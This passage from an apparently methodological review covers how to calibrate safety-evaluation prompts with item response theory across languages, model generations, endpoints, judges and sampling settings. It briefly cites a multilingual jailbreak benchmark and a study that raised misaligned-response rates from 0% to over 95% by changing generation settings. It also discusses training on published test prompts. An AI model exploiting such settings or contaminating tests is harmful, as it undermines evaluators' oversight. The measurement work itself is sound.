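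Dhar and colleagues then tested individual items for differential item functioning (DIF), using the quarter of items with the most stable difficulty ranks as anchors. On average, 48.3% of the mathematics items and 31.8% of the MMLU items differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions. In Swahili, the MMLU figure was 69%. The average shift, including shifts that were not significant, was 1.14 logits for mathematics and 1.50 for MMLU. Together, these shifts correspond to a change of roughly 22 percentage points in the chance of success.

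Those shifts are about as large as the ones on MultiJail, where a typical shift changes the log-odds of a safe response by 1.25. The agreement is suggestive, but the two studies differ in almost every other way. All the models in Dhar and colleagues' study had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and models that small may struggle with Swahili or Telugu in ways that larger ones don't.

If safety prompts behave like these capability items, the multi-group model for MultiJail is wrong to give each prompt the same discrimination in all ten languages. Choosing the most informative prompts in English and then using their translations is also risky. When Dhar and colleagues selected MMLU items in one language with the Rasch model, the ranking of held-out models in another language correlated with the full ranking at 0.88. When they selected items with the 2PL, the correlation fell to 0.78, mostly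 because the 2PL's difficulties carried over less well.

### Newer models and published prompts

As language models become safer, old anchors give less information about them. Suppose a laboratory runs 40 anchors with a = 1 on 20 new models, each four logits above the anchors' difficulty. The 800 responses will contain about 14 failures. Around 28 of the anchors will have no failures, and so no finite difficulty estimate in the new calibration. The link between the old and new calibrations will then depend on the remaining 12 or so.

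To avoid this, the laboratory has to add harder anchors while some current models still fail them, and link each generation to the next in a chain. Errors accumulate with each link. If each link has an independent standard error of 0.1 logits, the four links between the first and fifth calibrations have a combined standard error of 0.2 logits. Errors accumulate faster if they all go in the same direction.

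Training on published prompts produces this kind of error because the affected prompts become easier and none become harder. If half the anchors are affected, the evaluator faces the same one-sided condition as in the simulation. An evaluator can't detect the change from the responses alone if it affects every anchor.

Evaluators can check whether generated test prompts have leaked into training data by publishing half the clones of each parent and keeping the other half private. If the published clones become easier relative to the private ones, training data is a likely cause. The comparison will probably understate the problem, because training on one clone should also help with close rewordings of it.

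Adaptive tests reduce exposure as well. ATLAS chooses at random among the five most informative items at each step, and two models' tests typically shared between 11% and 24% of their items. But an evaluator who tests a commercial model through the developer's service still sends the developer the prompts.

### Changes behind an interface

Linking through common models works only if those models stay the same. Many language models are available only through an endpoint, the address to which an evaluator's program sends prompts, and the provider can change what runs behind it without changing the name. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) cites a case from 2023, when GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% in March to 51% in June.

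Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for changes in model behaviour over time in safety data. They sent 500 selected items to each of 16 endpoints a second time and compared the new scores with the stored ones. One endpoint's scores differed from those of two months earlier on 33.6% of the TruthfulQA items, compared with the 2.0% they expected from resampling. They conclude that the endpoint's behaviour had changed while its name stayed the same.

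The size of that change is less certain than the two percentages suggest, because with the same judge, the typical endpoint received different verdicts on 25% of TruthfulQA items between repeated collections. The case for a real change therefore depends on this endpoint having been unusually consistent before, as the 2.0% implies. Repeating the comparison with a steadier judge, such as the classifier for Do-Not-Answer, would give more convincing evidence.

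A count of disagreements also does not show the direction of the change. If as many scores improved as got worse, the endpoint's estimated ability could stay the same even though the difficulties of individual prompts changed. *Beyond the Mean* similarly argues that a gain of two percentage points between versions of a model can hide many different patterns of gains and losses. It borrows a method from psychotherapy research that counts a patient as changed only if the difference exceeds measurement error. For models, it estimates this error from repeated responses to the same item. With ten responses before and ten after, a pass rate near one half has to change by about 44 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

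The safest common models for linking are ones with downloadable weights that the evaluator stores and runs with fixed software. If the evaluator has to use an endpoint, comparing new responses with stored ones can reveal some model substitutions. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models this way.

### Changes of judge and sampling settings

A new judge can shift difficulties even if no model has changed. In Zhang and colleagues' data, this risk was greatest among the 100 largest language shifts, where judges disagreed on 17.7% of responses, compared with 9.8% for the others. Chance-corrected agreement between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 0.76 to 0.45. Across all the prompts, disagreement between judges was only weakly related to the size of a prompt's language shift, with a rank correlation of 0.10.

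Judging errors could have inflated some of those shifts, or the prompts might draw more ambiguous answers. Human reviewers would have to determine which explanation is right. In the published check, two people scored 30 responses per language, too few to compare the judge's accuracy between languages reliably.

Difficulty estimates are easiest to link across a change of judge, because the old and new judges can score the same stored responses. *The Wording Effect* found that swapping judges changed little, but it notes that two automated judges can agree and both be wrong.

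Sampling settings have more effect on which prompts a model fails than on its overall failure rate. Zhang and colleagues ran most of their models at four settings, with temperatures from 0.4 to 1.3. A model's overall failure rate varied by at most 2.5 percentage points across settings, and higher temperatures generally made failures more common. Agreement between settings on individual prompts was only 0.48 to 0.76 after correction for chance. Some of that disagreement would occur between two runs at the same setting, but disagreement was greater when the temperatures were further apart.

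The effect can be larger. Zhang and colleagues cite 2023 experiments in which Huang and colleagues raised the rate of misaligned responses from 0% to over 95% by varying the generation settings. Evaluators should therefore keep the settings fixed between calibrations. If a provider removes a setting or changes its default, evaluators can run one stored model with the old and new settings to measure how much the difficulties change.

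### Predicting the next generation

The most direct way to check whether difficulties hold over time would be to calibrate safety prompts on one generation of language models, then use those fixed difficulties to predict how the next generation responds. No one appears to have published such a study. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say their shortened tests don't show that the same items will remain informative for future models. Their held-out models were a random quarter of the same cohort, and the unseen model families in MultiJail dated from the same period as the others.

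Capability research has gone further in reusing old calibrations. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) calibrates benchmark questions once and then estimates a new model's ability from 50 questions per benchmark. It finds that ability rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute, which makes it easier to extrapolate to larger models. There is less reason to expect refusal to follow such a line, because developers deliberately set how often a model refuses and sometimes lower that rate to avoid over-refusal.

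Researchers could run a first version of the missing test on existing data. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues have released responses from 192 models, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to DeepSeek V4. Researchers could sort these models by release date, calibrate the prompts on the older half, and place each newer model on the scale using a few dozen of its responses. To pass the test, the fixed difficulties would have to predict the newer models' remaining responses better than the older models' plain pass rates do.

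With 96 models in each half and a = 1, a prompt's two difficulty estimates would each have a standard error of at least 0.2 logits, so a single prompt's drift would have to exceed about 0.6 logits to be distinguishable from chance. A much smaller drift could be detected by averaging over 100 prompts in one style and comparing them with unaltered prompts.
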